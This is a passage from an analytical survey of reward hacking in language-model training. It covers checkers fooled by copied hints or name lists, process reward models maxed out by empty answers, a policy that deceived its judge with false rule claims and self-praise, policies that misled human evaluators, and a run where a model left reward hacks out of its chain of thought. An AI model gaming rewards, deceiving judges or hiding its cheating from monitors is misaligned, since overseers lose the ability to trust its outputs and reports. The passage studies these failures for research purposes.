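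Moya and colleagues also prove that nobody can tell from the training record whether this is happening, even if the record contains every question, response and verdict. The record would be the same whether all the accepted answers were right or some were wrong, because the verdicts would be the same. The proof assumes that nobody has any other information about correctness. An engineer can find the errors by reading the responses and redoing the arithmetic, but is then acting as a second checker.

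In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2-0.5B to replace a string of digits according to given rules, using a checker that looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right final digits and wrong earlier ones, so the model could pass the check by copying the hint. The researchers had first trained the model on examples that included copied hints, so it didn't have to discover this shortcut. The checker eventually accepted 99.4% of the model's responses, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers audited a random quarter of the accepted responses and used the results to correct the training updates, 95.2% of the model's responses were correct.

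### Loopholes that nobody planted

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure with a checker that nobody had sabotaged. Models were given descriptions of trains, some labelled eastbound, and asked for a rule that explained the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The checker tested only whether the answer gave each train the right label. Some models listed the eastbound trains by name, and others wrote the same list in the form of a rule.

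To catch this, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and checked each answer again. A real rule still works after the change, but a list of names doesn't. The table shows results on the 250 hardest tasks.

| Model | Solved with a real rule, % | Passed only by a shortcut, number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50 | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44 | 59 |
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning effort | 8 | 0 |
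| GPT-5 nano | 3 | 184 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2 | 7 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 0 |

Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to RLVR because none of the models without that training used them. The comparison is suggestive at best. The researchers had to presume which OpenAI models received RLVR, because OpenAI hasn't published how it trained them. The two OLMo-3 models that definitely received it took no shortcuts, but OLMo-3.1, which had longer RLVR training, took 13 across all the tasks.

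Their controlled experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on these tasks, one with the original checker and one with the renaming test. For the copy trained with the original checker, rewards from both checkers rose together until about step 250. The original checker's reward then kept climbing while the renaming test's levelled off, and by step 500 they were 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. For the copy trained with the renaming test, the two rewards never diverged. Listing the trains passes the original checker on every task of this kind, so training can easily reinforce that shortcut.

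Incomplete software tests were less dangerous in Zhang's experiment, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026). Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 programming tasks from MBPP. One set of runs used the benchmark's original tests, about three per task, and the other used a later set of about 105 per task. Zhang registered the main predictions and analyses in advance, which makes it harder to pick a favourable result afterwards.

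The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the model trained with the larger set of tests was only 0.20 points more accurate on new tasks, and the statistical upper bound on its advantage was 0.75 points. Zhang judged that 47.57% of the 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set were wrong, so part of the extra reward went to programs with real bugs.

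The policy doesn't seem to have learned to seek out rewards for wrong programs. Their share of the accepted programs was steady from the first steps, and the untrained model already wrote the same kinds. In the largest group of errors, all 55 programs were different. A bug that passes three weak tests on one task probably won't help on the next, whereas "Certainly" or a list of trains is rewarded every time. Models from two other families, with 1.3 and 1 billion parameters, also showed no clear effect on new tasks. Zhang makes no claim beyond models of this size and short training runs, and a more capable model might find a trick that passes many weak test suites.

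### Mostly Qwen, mostly mathematics

These results come from a narrow set of experiments. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. Most tasks are mathematical, and the models rarely exceed 32 billion parameters. Several central results depend on a single training run or a single pairing of policy and judge. Leaked test questions also cast doubt on scores from Qwen's mathematics models. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of checkers for agents that carry out long tasks, although developers increasingly train models for that work.

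Zhu and Kang's database experiment was an exception in using larger models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, but it tested wrong answer keys rather than triggers. Egashira and colleagues repeated their main experiment on a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model and saw the same pattern, including the "python" collapse. This is evidence that larger models aren't automatically immune, but the task was still decimal arithmetic, and the researchers had planted the loophole themselves.

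## What models learn from step scores and judges

Step graders and judges are trained models, so they have exploitable errors even when nobody plants them. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, on AIME 2024 problems. The only reward was the score from a process reward model (PRM), and they tracked accuracy separately.

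The experiment used two PRMs. With a small one from Skywork, the reward climbed from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never got above about 4%. With the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter grader, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The second result is more surprising, because this grader had been good at finding errors on the ProcessBench benchmark.

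### What each step grader predicts

The Skywork grader estimates the chance that a solution will end in the right answer, so Tiwari and colleagues used its score for the last step as the reward. Such a grader learns whatever distinguishes successful solutions in its training data, which can include style as well as logic. The policy, which could solve hardly any AIME problems, could still learn to write more like a model that solves them.

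Even when every solution in a group is wrong, a process reward model rarely gives them all the same score, and GRPO magnifies the small differences. Training therefore strongly encourages whichever wrong solution scored highest.

To find out how much of the reward depended on style, the researchers reworded the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average reward on these problems from 0.246 to 0.641. Rewording the solutions lowered it to 0.472, which removed 43% of the gain.

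The paper attributes the remaining 57% to content, but this doesn't show that the reasoning improved. Accuracy on the training problems had stayed near zero, so a lot of this content was probably wrong mathematics that the grader rated as promising.

When the researchers reworded ordinary solutions before training, a larger Skywork grader's scores fell by only 0.02 on average. A developer who had run only this test would have concluded that style hardly mattered. The two graders differ in size, so the comparison isn't exact.

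The Qwen grader looks for the first wrong step, and the researchers used its lowest step score as the reward. The policy ended up giving the same response to every problem, a single sentence saying it would solve the problem. That sentence makes no mathematical claim, so it contains no error.

If a solution's reward is its lowest step score, a policy can delete its weakest step instead of improving it as intended, and raise the reward just as well. Suppose a policy gets each step right 80% of the time, independently of the others. A ten-step solution then has an 11% chance of containing no errors, while a response with no real steps can't contain an error. On the toy question, a response that only promised to simplify 16/64 would outscore D, even though D began with a correct division.

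Tiwari and colleagues also searched for strings of text that would raise a grader's score for flawed solutions. The best 100-token string raised the small Skywork grader's average on unseen problems from 0.305 to 0.924. The larger Skywork grader's average rose only from 0.320 to 0.377, and the Qwen grader's fell from 0.287 to 0.245. Although the Qwen grader withstood this attack, it gave full marks to empty responses in training. The search missed this weakness because it only added text to existing solutions.

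This experiment is close to a worst case for step scores. The training set was tiny, since the AIME has 30 problems a year, and the 1.5-billion-parameter policy was too weak to solve most of them. In the *Math-Shepherd* experiment, by contrast, step rewards improved a model's accuracy on GSM8K. That model could already solve most of the questions, so it could realistically earn more reward by reasoning better. Step scores are probably most dangerous when getting a high score from the grader is much easier than solving the problem.

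### Policies that deceived a stronger judge

A judge that reasons before giving its score should be harder to fool. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* tested this with a strong model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, as the "gold" judge, whose scores from 0 to 9 defined the quality of responses to a wide range of requests. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models on about 164,000 examples to reproduce those scores.

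Some of these smaller judges gave a score directly. Others wrote out their reasoning first, and most of these had learned to do so by imitating the gold judge's reasoning. Each judge then supplied the rewards for training policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the gold judge scored the results. The table reports agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement.

| Judge that supplied the rewards | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' final scores from gold judge |
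|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| 4B, imitated gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, imitated gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | High |
| 8B, learned to reason without imitation | 86.0 | Low |

Almost every policy eventually earned close to the maximum score from the judge that trained it. When that judge didn't reason, the policy's scores from the gold judge rose for a while and then fell sharply. Larger judges delayed the fall, but neither they nor a penalty for drifting from the starting model prevented it. A judge's agreement with the gold judge was a poor predictor of how well it would work for training, since the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge less than either of the 14-billion-parameter judges did.

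Policies trained by judges that had imitated the gold judge's reasoning appeared to avoid this problem, but at least one got its high gold scores by misleading the gold judge. The policies' gold scores rose slowly for roughly 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. The researchers read more than 100 responses from one policy, based on Llama-3.1-8B, and found that it had stopped helping users. Instead, it made false claims about the rules it had to follow and praised its own response. The gold judge gave these responses high scores even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to guard against this behaviour.

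The Llama policy also fooled GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, slightly above DeepSeek-R1 and not far below o3, but 39.1% on the benchmark's harder general prompts. Another Llama policy, trained by a reasoning judge that compared pairs of responses, also learned to manipulate the judge. It scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts, about level with o3.

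The researchers conclude that reasoning judges are more effective, provided that they learn from the gold judge's reasoning and reason at length. But if the high gold scores came from deception, these same conditions may let a deception carry over from one judge to another. A small judge that imitates the gold judge's reasoning could learn to make the same mistakes, so a trick that works on the small judge would also work on the gold judge. That would explain why policies trained with judges that hadn't imitated the gold judge fooled only their own judge. Imitation can't be the whole explanation, though, because the trick also worked on GPT-4.1, and no judge had been trained on GPT-4.1's reasoning.

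Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn more generally in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that rewards from an AI judge have the same blind spots as the judge. The result complicates a common test for reward hacking, in which developers score the policy with a stronger judge and check whether the two judges' scores diverge. In this case, the stronger judge's scores rose as the policy stopped doing its task, and the researchers discovered why by reading the responses.

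### Rubrics that reward saying more

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, relied less on any single judge, using a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. Either GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap and less accurate, or gpt-oss-120b judged which criteria a response met.

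Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last check, and calculated what share of them the whole panel rejected:

$$E = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}.$$

$w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$. $N_k$ is 1 if the training judge has newly credited the criterion, and $J_k$ is 1 if all three panel members mark it as unmet.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
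|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rise under GPT-4o-mini could partly be an artefact of counting only new credits. Once a policy stops improving, most new credits may come from random changes in the judge's verdicts on borderline cases, and many of those credits will be wrong. But random changes wouldn't explain why GPT-4o-mini's rewards kept climbing while the panel's levelled off. On the separate HealthBench test, the medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The one trained with gpt-oss-120b was still improving when training ended.

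Judges wrongly gave credit to responses that met only part of a requirement, implied something the rubric required them to state, or mentioned the right topic without making the specific claim. Each kind of mistake accounted for roughly a third of 53,447 cases. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as gpt-oss-120b, but in nearly the same proportions. The better judge therefore had the same weaknesses but gave the policy far fewer chances to benefit from them.

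#### A better judge can't supply missing criteria

Even a perfect judge is limited by its rubric. The three-judge panel preferred the medical policy trained by gpt-oss-120b to the untrained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. On seven-point scales, the judges rated the trained policy's responses 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

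Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to the rubrics' weighting. About 90% of the weight went to criteria that rewarded a response for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% to criteria that checked whether claims were true or penalised unwanted content. It is easy to list what a good answer should mention but hard to list every way in which an answer might mislead. During training, responses grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

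That explanation rests on correlations, and the researchers trained each version only once. The judges that found the decline were also language models. However, learned graders have often favoured longer responses, whereas this panel preferred the untrained model's shorter ones, so its preference is harder to dismiss as a familiar bias.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) also points out that when criteria are added up, a response can make up for missing a critical one by meeting easier ones. Under the sodium bicarbonate rubric from Gunjal and colleagues, for example, a response that recommended a dangerous dose and fell into the listed pitfall, but met every other criterion, would score 3.4/5.3, or 0.64. A short response that used the formula, recommended the safe dose and avoided the pitfall, but met no other criterion, would score 2.9/5.3, or 0.55. One alternative is to group criteria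 and give credit for a group only if a response meets every criterion in it.

Training on rubrics doesn't always make responses worse. Experts usually preferred the research plans from Goel and colleagues' trained model, but Goel's team had stopped training early to limit how much the model exploited the grader. So training on rubrics may help at first and then do harm, in which case developers need to know when to stop.

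#### Knowing when to stop

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a stopping signal that requires no other judge. They show the policy the rubric, let it write responses, and measure how likely it would have been to write the same responses without the rubric. For a response $o$ to question $x$ with rubric $C$, the signal is the average, per token, of

$$\log \pi(o \mid x) - \log \pi(o \mid x, C).$$

The value is normally negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria without being prompted. In every run, the value and the panel's rubric score peaked within 100 steps of each other. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, both peaked in the middle of training, while the training reward kept rising almost to the end.

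This signal can show that a policy has stopped learning to meet the rubric's criteria, but not that the criteria are wrong. The signal kept improving throughout the gpt-oss-120b runs, even though the panel preferred the untrained model when judging without rubrics.

Other researchers try to limit exploitation or make it easier to detect. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each step so that the policy can't keep optimising for the same list. This may help with flaws in particular criteria, but if 90% of the weight rewards inclusion, most selections will reward it too. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs rubrics before training, which could add the missing penalties if the repair process identifies them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant known biases in a judge so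 they can identify when exploitation starts and test ways to detect it.

### Whether people catch what judges miss

Reading the responses exposed the Llama policy's deception, but people can miss errors too, especially when short of time. In an early experiment, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on an imitation of human approval makes a policy's mistakes harder for people to see.

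The experiments used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model based on Llama-2-7B chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. People with access to the passage then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote programs, and computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether each one worked. The students could run the programs and write their own tests.

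For the passages, one version of the policy learned from a reward model trained on people's assessments of such arguments, and another learned from a general preference model trained on chatbot users' votes. For programming, the policy received a reward for passing the two simplest tests, because the students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Source of the reward | Evaluators' errors before training, % | After, % | Wrong outputs accepted before, % | After, % |
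|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model for arguments | 42.9 | 58.5 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| General preference model | 40.8 | 48.2 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Two simplest tests | 31.3 | 45.7 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

People approved the trained models' outputs 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points more often, respectively, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. With the first reward model, evaluators became less accurate than a coin flip. The programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless. Wrong programs from the trained model were less readable and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

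#### A grader that never saw the story

Later work cast doubt on the explanation for these results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that neither reward model received the passage. Each received only the question, the two possible answers and the policy's argument, so it could score how convincing the argument sounded but could not check it against the passage.

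The policy was also given little of the story. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the code cut them to fewer than 500. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. Because the policy usually had to guess and the reward model couldn't distinguish right guesses from wrong ones, the policy could learn almost nothing except persuasive writing.

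Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general preference model, but this time they used the newer Llama 3.1, had the model reason before it answered, and gave the full passages to both the policy and the grader. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. However, the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so the missing text can't have been the only cause of that pattern.

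The original study's lead author told Chandna and colleagues that the information was left out deliberately, because human judges in earlier research hadn't seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help in checking an argument. They didn't repeat the human study or test the other reward model.

The original measurements still show that people who can read the passage can be misled by arguments that a policy learned to write for an uninformed grader. But they are poor evidence that ordinary preference training has this effect, because most developers would try to give the policy and the grader the information they need.

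The programming result is less vulnerable to this criticism, though the code also cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. The weak reward was an explicit part of that experiment's design, and its correlation with the evaluators' verdicts (0.59) was almost as high as the correlation between evaluators (0.63). Wen and colleagues also trained policies on actual correctness, which gave more correct outputs and made mistakes that misled people far less often. So the reward seems to have caused the problem, and reinforcement learning with a better one reduced it.

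### Sounder reasoning or tidier reasoning

Step graders, and any judge that reads the chain of thought, influence what a policy writes in its reasoning as well as what it answers. The policy can earn more reward by reasoning better or by making its reasoning look better. Ding and colleagues found that penalising right answers with flawed reasoning led to higher accuracy on AIME 2024, which is some evidence of real improvement. Tiwari and colleagues' policy, however, gained much of its reward from style.

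Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) describes a training run in which the policy learned to leave some reward hacks out of its reasoning. The report analyses the run to estimate what happens when training acts on the chain of thought. Cheng (2026) quotes the figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the run, terms associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning grew from 11.2% to 36.4%.

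If a grader marks down reasoning that mentions a shortcut, the incentive is easy to write down. Suppose the shortcut raises the reward by $b$, the reasoning mentions it with probability $m$, and each mention costs $c$. The shortcut is then worth

$$b - cm$$

on average. The policy can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut, but then it loses $b$ as well. If it keeps the shortcut and mentions it less often, it keeps $b$ and pays less. A penalty on the reasoning can work only if the policy finds it easier to stop cheating than to stop writing about it.

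The 61% figure overstates the drop in the number of hacks the model openly admitted. If the signs in its solutions track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks by the end for every 100 at the start. The number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46. The model still mentioned most of its hacks but used far fewer of the telltale terms, so someone who searched its reasoning for those terms would have concluded that hacking had become much rarer.

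Google also did a comparison run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which supports the view that pressure on the reasoning caused the decline.

The run was small and wasn't part of any production model, and Google inferred the hacks from features of the solutions. Other models might react differently. Cheng notes that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their chain of thought, which could make it easier for them to leave things out. The figures are also about mentions of cheating, whereas a step grader checks for invalid steps, and a policy can't always omit a step and still reach the answer. The policy can more easily omit one when it already knows or can guess the answer, and then a clean chain of thought is weak evidence of how it got there.

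## Whether graders keep up as models grow stronger

A grader that works for one model may fail for a stronger one, because stronger models make different mistakes and attempt harder problems. Fewer people can write answer keys for those problems or check the reasoning in the solutions. Without an answer key, developers need a judge that can assess the solution itself, or a model that writes proofs a program can check.

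### Mistakes that leave fewer traces

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems and then judge one another's solutions without the answer key. Nobody had trained the solvers to score well with these judges, so the test leaves out the ways a policy can learn to deceive its judge during training.

On mathematics, the judge Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Problem difficulty probably doesn't explain the difference, because the comparison used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, and difficulty had no consistent effect on how often judges caught mistakes.

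Suppose half of each model's solutions are right and the judge accepts every right one. Then 76% of the solutions it accepts from Llama are right, but only 55% of those it accepts from Qwen3, little better than the 50% it would get by accepting everything. $J$, the judge's acceptance rate for right solutions minus its rate for wrong ones, is at most 0.68 for Llama and 0.17 for Qwen3. If the same thing happened during training, the judge's signal would weaken as the policy improved.

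Weak models often contradict themselves, which a judge can detect without understanding the problem. A separate language model searched the solutions for such surface errors and found fewer in those from stronger models. A strong model is more likely to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it. For example, it might solve $x^2=5x$ by dividing both sides by $x$, which loses the solution $x=0$. Every later line can follow correctly from the one before, so the judge has to detect the missing case.

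Faulty answer keys may also contribute. If 1% of the keys are wrong, they account for about 1% of the apparent mistakes of a model that solves half the problems, but about 16% of those of a model that solves 95%. A judge is right to accept these answers, even though the key marks them wrong. This could explain only a small part of a fall from 68% to 17%, but it will matter more as models improve.

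Judges also reject many correct solutions to hard problems, partly because they tend to compare each solution with their own answer. In 39.1% of these false rejections, the judge's own solution contained a mistake. The rest must have had different causes, so better problem-solving alone might not prevent them.

#### Where a stronger judge stops helping

Zhou and colleagues scored each judge by averaging the share of right solutions it accepted and the share of wrong ones it rejected, so guessing scores 0.5. On mathematics problems that the models solved 40–50% of the time, this score rose steadily with the judge's own problem-solving ability. On problems that the models solved only 10–30% of the time, it levelled off at about 0.65, which corresponds to a $J$ of 0.3. On hard questions in general knowledge and logical reasoning, stronger judges did hardly any better than weak ones.

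The researchers also used judges to filter 64 solutions per problem. Filtering helped most when the solver was fairly weak. On one set of moderately easy problems, the larger of two Gemma models was 10.3 points more accurate than the smaller. When GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions, the gap shrank to 2.5 points. For strong solvers, and for the easiest and hardest problems, replacing a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge with GPT-4o made little difference, and neither judge raised accuracy by more than about 10 points.

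These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current judges are far more capable. But solvers have improved too, so judges must improve as quickly to keep up. In tests, models trained to reason at length had the same difficulty with stronger solvers' mistakes, so longer reasoning by the judge doesn't remove it.

### Rejecting a proof at the first objection

Newer models still differ mainly in how well they find errors. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges up to GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro on human-graded contest proofs. Strong and weak judges accepted correct proofs at similar rates, but strong judges caught many more of the flawed ones.

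If a judge often overlooks an error, asking it several times and taking a majority vote won't help. Suppose it notices a particular flaw in 30% of readings and wrongly objects to a sound proof in 2%, and that the readings are independent. The probability that at least one of seven readings catches the flaw is

$$1-0.7^7 = 0.92,$$

but the probability that at least four do is only 0.13. Developers can therefore catch more flaws by rejecting a proof after a single objection. The cost is that a sound proof now survives all seven readings only 87% of the time.

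Huang and colleagues applied this rule more efficiently by having the judge read the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stop once it found an error. On 1,000 contest solutions, this raised the share of flawed proofs that GPT-5-mini rejected from about 66% to 82%, but lowered the share of sound proofs it accepted from 92% to 85%.

The researchers reread proofs that the human markers had passed and the judges had rejected, and found that the judges were right to reject some of them.

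| Judge | Cases reread | Serious error that the markers had missed | Minor error | Baseless objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 1 | 1 | 18 |

The sample is small, and the researchers were reviewing cases that counted against their own method. If they are right, though, a judge that finds errors the markers missed will lose marks for it, so these labels can no longer measure how good the strongest judges are. The result fits with GPT-5's 90.8% accuracy on the Open Proof Corpus, which was about the rate at which two human judges agreed.

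An answer key can make up for some of a judge's weakness. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) wanted to compare complete written proofs, but they chose problems with known final answers. The open model gpt-oss-120b first checked the final answer and then whether each step had enough justification. Its verdicts on 200 solutions were 93.5% accurate. The reference was GPT-5.4's verdicts, with people resolving disagreements between the two models, so any mistake that both models made would have gone unnoticed. Petrov and colleagues say that reliable checking without a known answer needs the strongest models, which would have cost too much for their project.

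### Training the judge and the policy together

*DeepSeekMath-V2* is the most developed attempt to make a judge keep pace with stronger models. It trained a language model to grade whole proofs without a reference solution. DeepSeek's researchers argued that a model could learn to do this because mathematicians can find a fault in a proof without knowing the correct one. The model's grades would then serve as a reward for proof-writing, and spending more computing power on grading could help it find errors that a single reading missed.

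They collected 17,503 competition problems that required proofs and had an earlier DeepSeek model write solutions. Mathematical experts scored a sample of these. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, one with sound logic but minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. The judge learned by reinforcement learning to list the problems it found in a proof and then give a score. If the expert's score was $s$ and the judge's was $s'$, the judge earned

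$$R_{\text{score}} = 1-|s'-s|,$$

provided that it kept to the required format. A judge that gave 0.5 to a worthless proof would therefore earn half the reward.

#### A judge for the judge

This reward depended only on the judge's score, so the judge could earn the full reward by correctly giving a flawed proof 0 while inventing the faults it listed. Wang, Liu and colleagues measured the same weakness in judges that compare two responses, and DeepSeek's remedy was similar to theirs.

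Experts marked a set of the judge's analyses for whether the faults were real and justified the score. DeepSeek trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict these marks and multiplied its mark into the first judge's reward:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}.$$

An analysis that gave the right score but cited nonexistent faults now received little or no reward. The average quality of the judge's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its proof scores stayed as accurate as before.

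However, both of those quality figures came from the meta-verifier. The judge had been trained to raise the meta-verifier's scores, so the scores could rise without the analyses getting better, just as policies have learned to exploit their judges. It would have been better evidence if experts had assessed the analyses from before and after this training.

#### Rewarding the policy for admitting faults

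DeepSeek then used the judge to train a policy to write proofs. When asked to assess its own work, the policy tended to claim that its proofs were correct even when the judge could easily find flaws in them. The researchers therefore had it write a proof followed by a self-assessment, and rewarded both. If the judge gives the proof a score of $s$, the policy predicts $s'$, and the self-assessment gets a quality mark of $q$, the reward is

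$$0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,q.$$

The table shows the highest reward available in five cases, with $q$ set to 1.

| Judge's score for the proof | Policy's score for its own proof | Highest possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A policy that can't produce a sound proof gets a higher reward for admitting this than for bluffing. The reward is higher still if it finds and fixes the flaw before submitting. But these incentives fail if the judge misses an error, because the policy then gets the full reward of 1.00 for a flawed proof and a false claim that it is sound.

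#### Labels from repeated checking

As the policy improved, its proofs contained subtler errors, and experts needed longer to mark them. DeepSeek replaced the experts with a procedure that used more computing power:

1. The judge analyses a proof many times.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a fault, the meta-verifier assesses it several times, and the analysis counts as valid if most of the assessments confirm it.
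3. If enough valid analyses agree on the lowest score that any analysis gave, the proof gets that score as its label.
4. If no analysis finds a genuine fault, the proof gets a 1.
5. In any other case, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

The judge then trains on the new labels, which can make it reliable at finding faults it previously found only occasionally. The procedure did all the labelling in the last two rounds of training. DeepSeek says checks showed good agreement with experts but gives no figures.

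The procedure works only if the judge has some chance of detecting the fault. If each reading has a 5% chance, 64 independent readings have a 96% chance of finding it at least once. If each has a 0.1% chance, 64 readings have only a 6% chance. An error that the judge almost never detects will therefore usually get a label of 1, and the next judge will be trained to accept it. Repeated checking can help a judge catch errors it detects only occasionally, but those it almost never detects still require another source of labels, such as an expert.

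#### Which results people graded

Experts graded the main results, which are on competition problems. DeepSeek's final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on another from the China contest. On the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. DeepSeek's experts also graded its proofs for IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 problems. The model beat Google DeepMind's Olympiad system on the easier half and was competitive with it on the harder half.

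The model's own judge graded the other results. In one, the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a set of 91 problems at the level of China's national high-school league. In another, on 31 problems from the 2024 Olympiad shortlist, proofs earned higher scores after the model revised them. Unlike its competitors, the model was trained to score well with this judge, so I would give the comparison with them much less weight than the expert grades.

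For the three competitions, DeepSeek used the judge as a filter. The search started with 64 proofs of each problem and 64 checks of each proof, or 4,096 checks per problem. The model then revised the best candidates for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. The proofs that fully solved a problem had passed every check, and in the other proofs the model usually identified the real faults.

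This is good evidence for the judge, because searching for the highest-scoring proof should also find flawed proofs that the judge scores highly. But twenty fully solved problems are too few to show that such errors are rare. Even if every proof that passed was sound, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%. All the problems also came from competitions, where proofs are at most a few pages long and somebody already knows a solution.

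### Harder proofs and research ideas

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested ordinary language models as judges of more advanced mathematics. Five models wrote proofs for 272 problems from late undergraduate and early graduate courses. Forty-eight specialists spent more than 1,000 hours grading the proofs, usually with two people per problem and a third to settle disagreements. The specialists gave 67.7% of the proofs a passing score, which was at least 0.9 out of 1.

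Seven judges then graded the same proofs, and the table shows three of those judges. I calculated the rejection rates for GPT-5.2 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, and the values of $J$, from the other figures.

| Judge | All proofs passed, % | Flawed proofs passed, % | Sound proofs rejected, % | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1 | 38.0 | 9 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2 | 39.6 | 12.3 | 0.48 |
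| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2 | 74.8 | 2 | 0.23 |

DeepSeek-V3's pass rate was the closest to the specialists', but only because its wrong passes and wrong fails partly cancelled out. Even GPT-5.2 Pro, the best judge overall, passed more than a third of the proofs that the specialists failed.

Strictness also varied by subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick scored proofs 0.36 higher on average than the specialists did. Combinatorics proofs often have to construct an object with particular properties, and a proof can look complete without showing that its construction works. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored proofs about 0.15 too low, apparently because they marked proofs down for omitting steps that a specialist would take for granted.

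Combinatorics was one of the solvers' weakest subjects, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 passing only 27.3% of the time. A judge that passed every proof would inflate scores most in the subjects with the most flawed proofs, so these averages don't show that the judges understand combinatorics less well. Whatever the cause, the reward is least accurate where the policy has most to learn, which is bad for training.

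Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter rubric, which penalised proofs that relied on advanced theorems without deriving them. The correlation between its scores and the specialists' barely changed, going from 0.69 to 0.67. The researchers conclude that judges apply their own standard of rigour, largely regardless of such instructions. But the specialists hadn't graded with the stricter rubric, so the experiment doesn't show that a rubric closer to their standard would also have made little difference.

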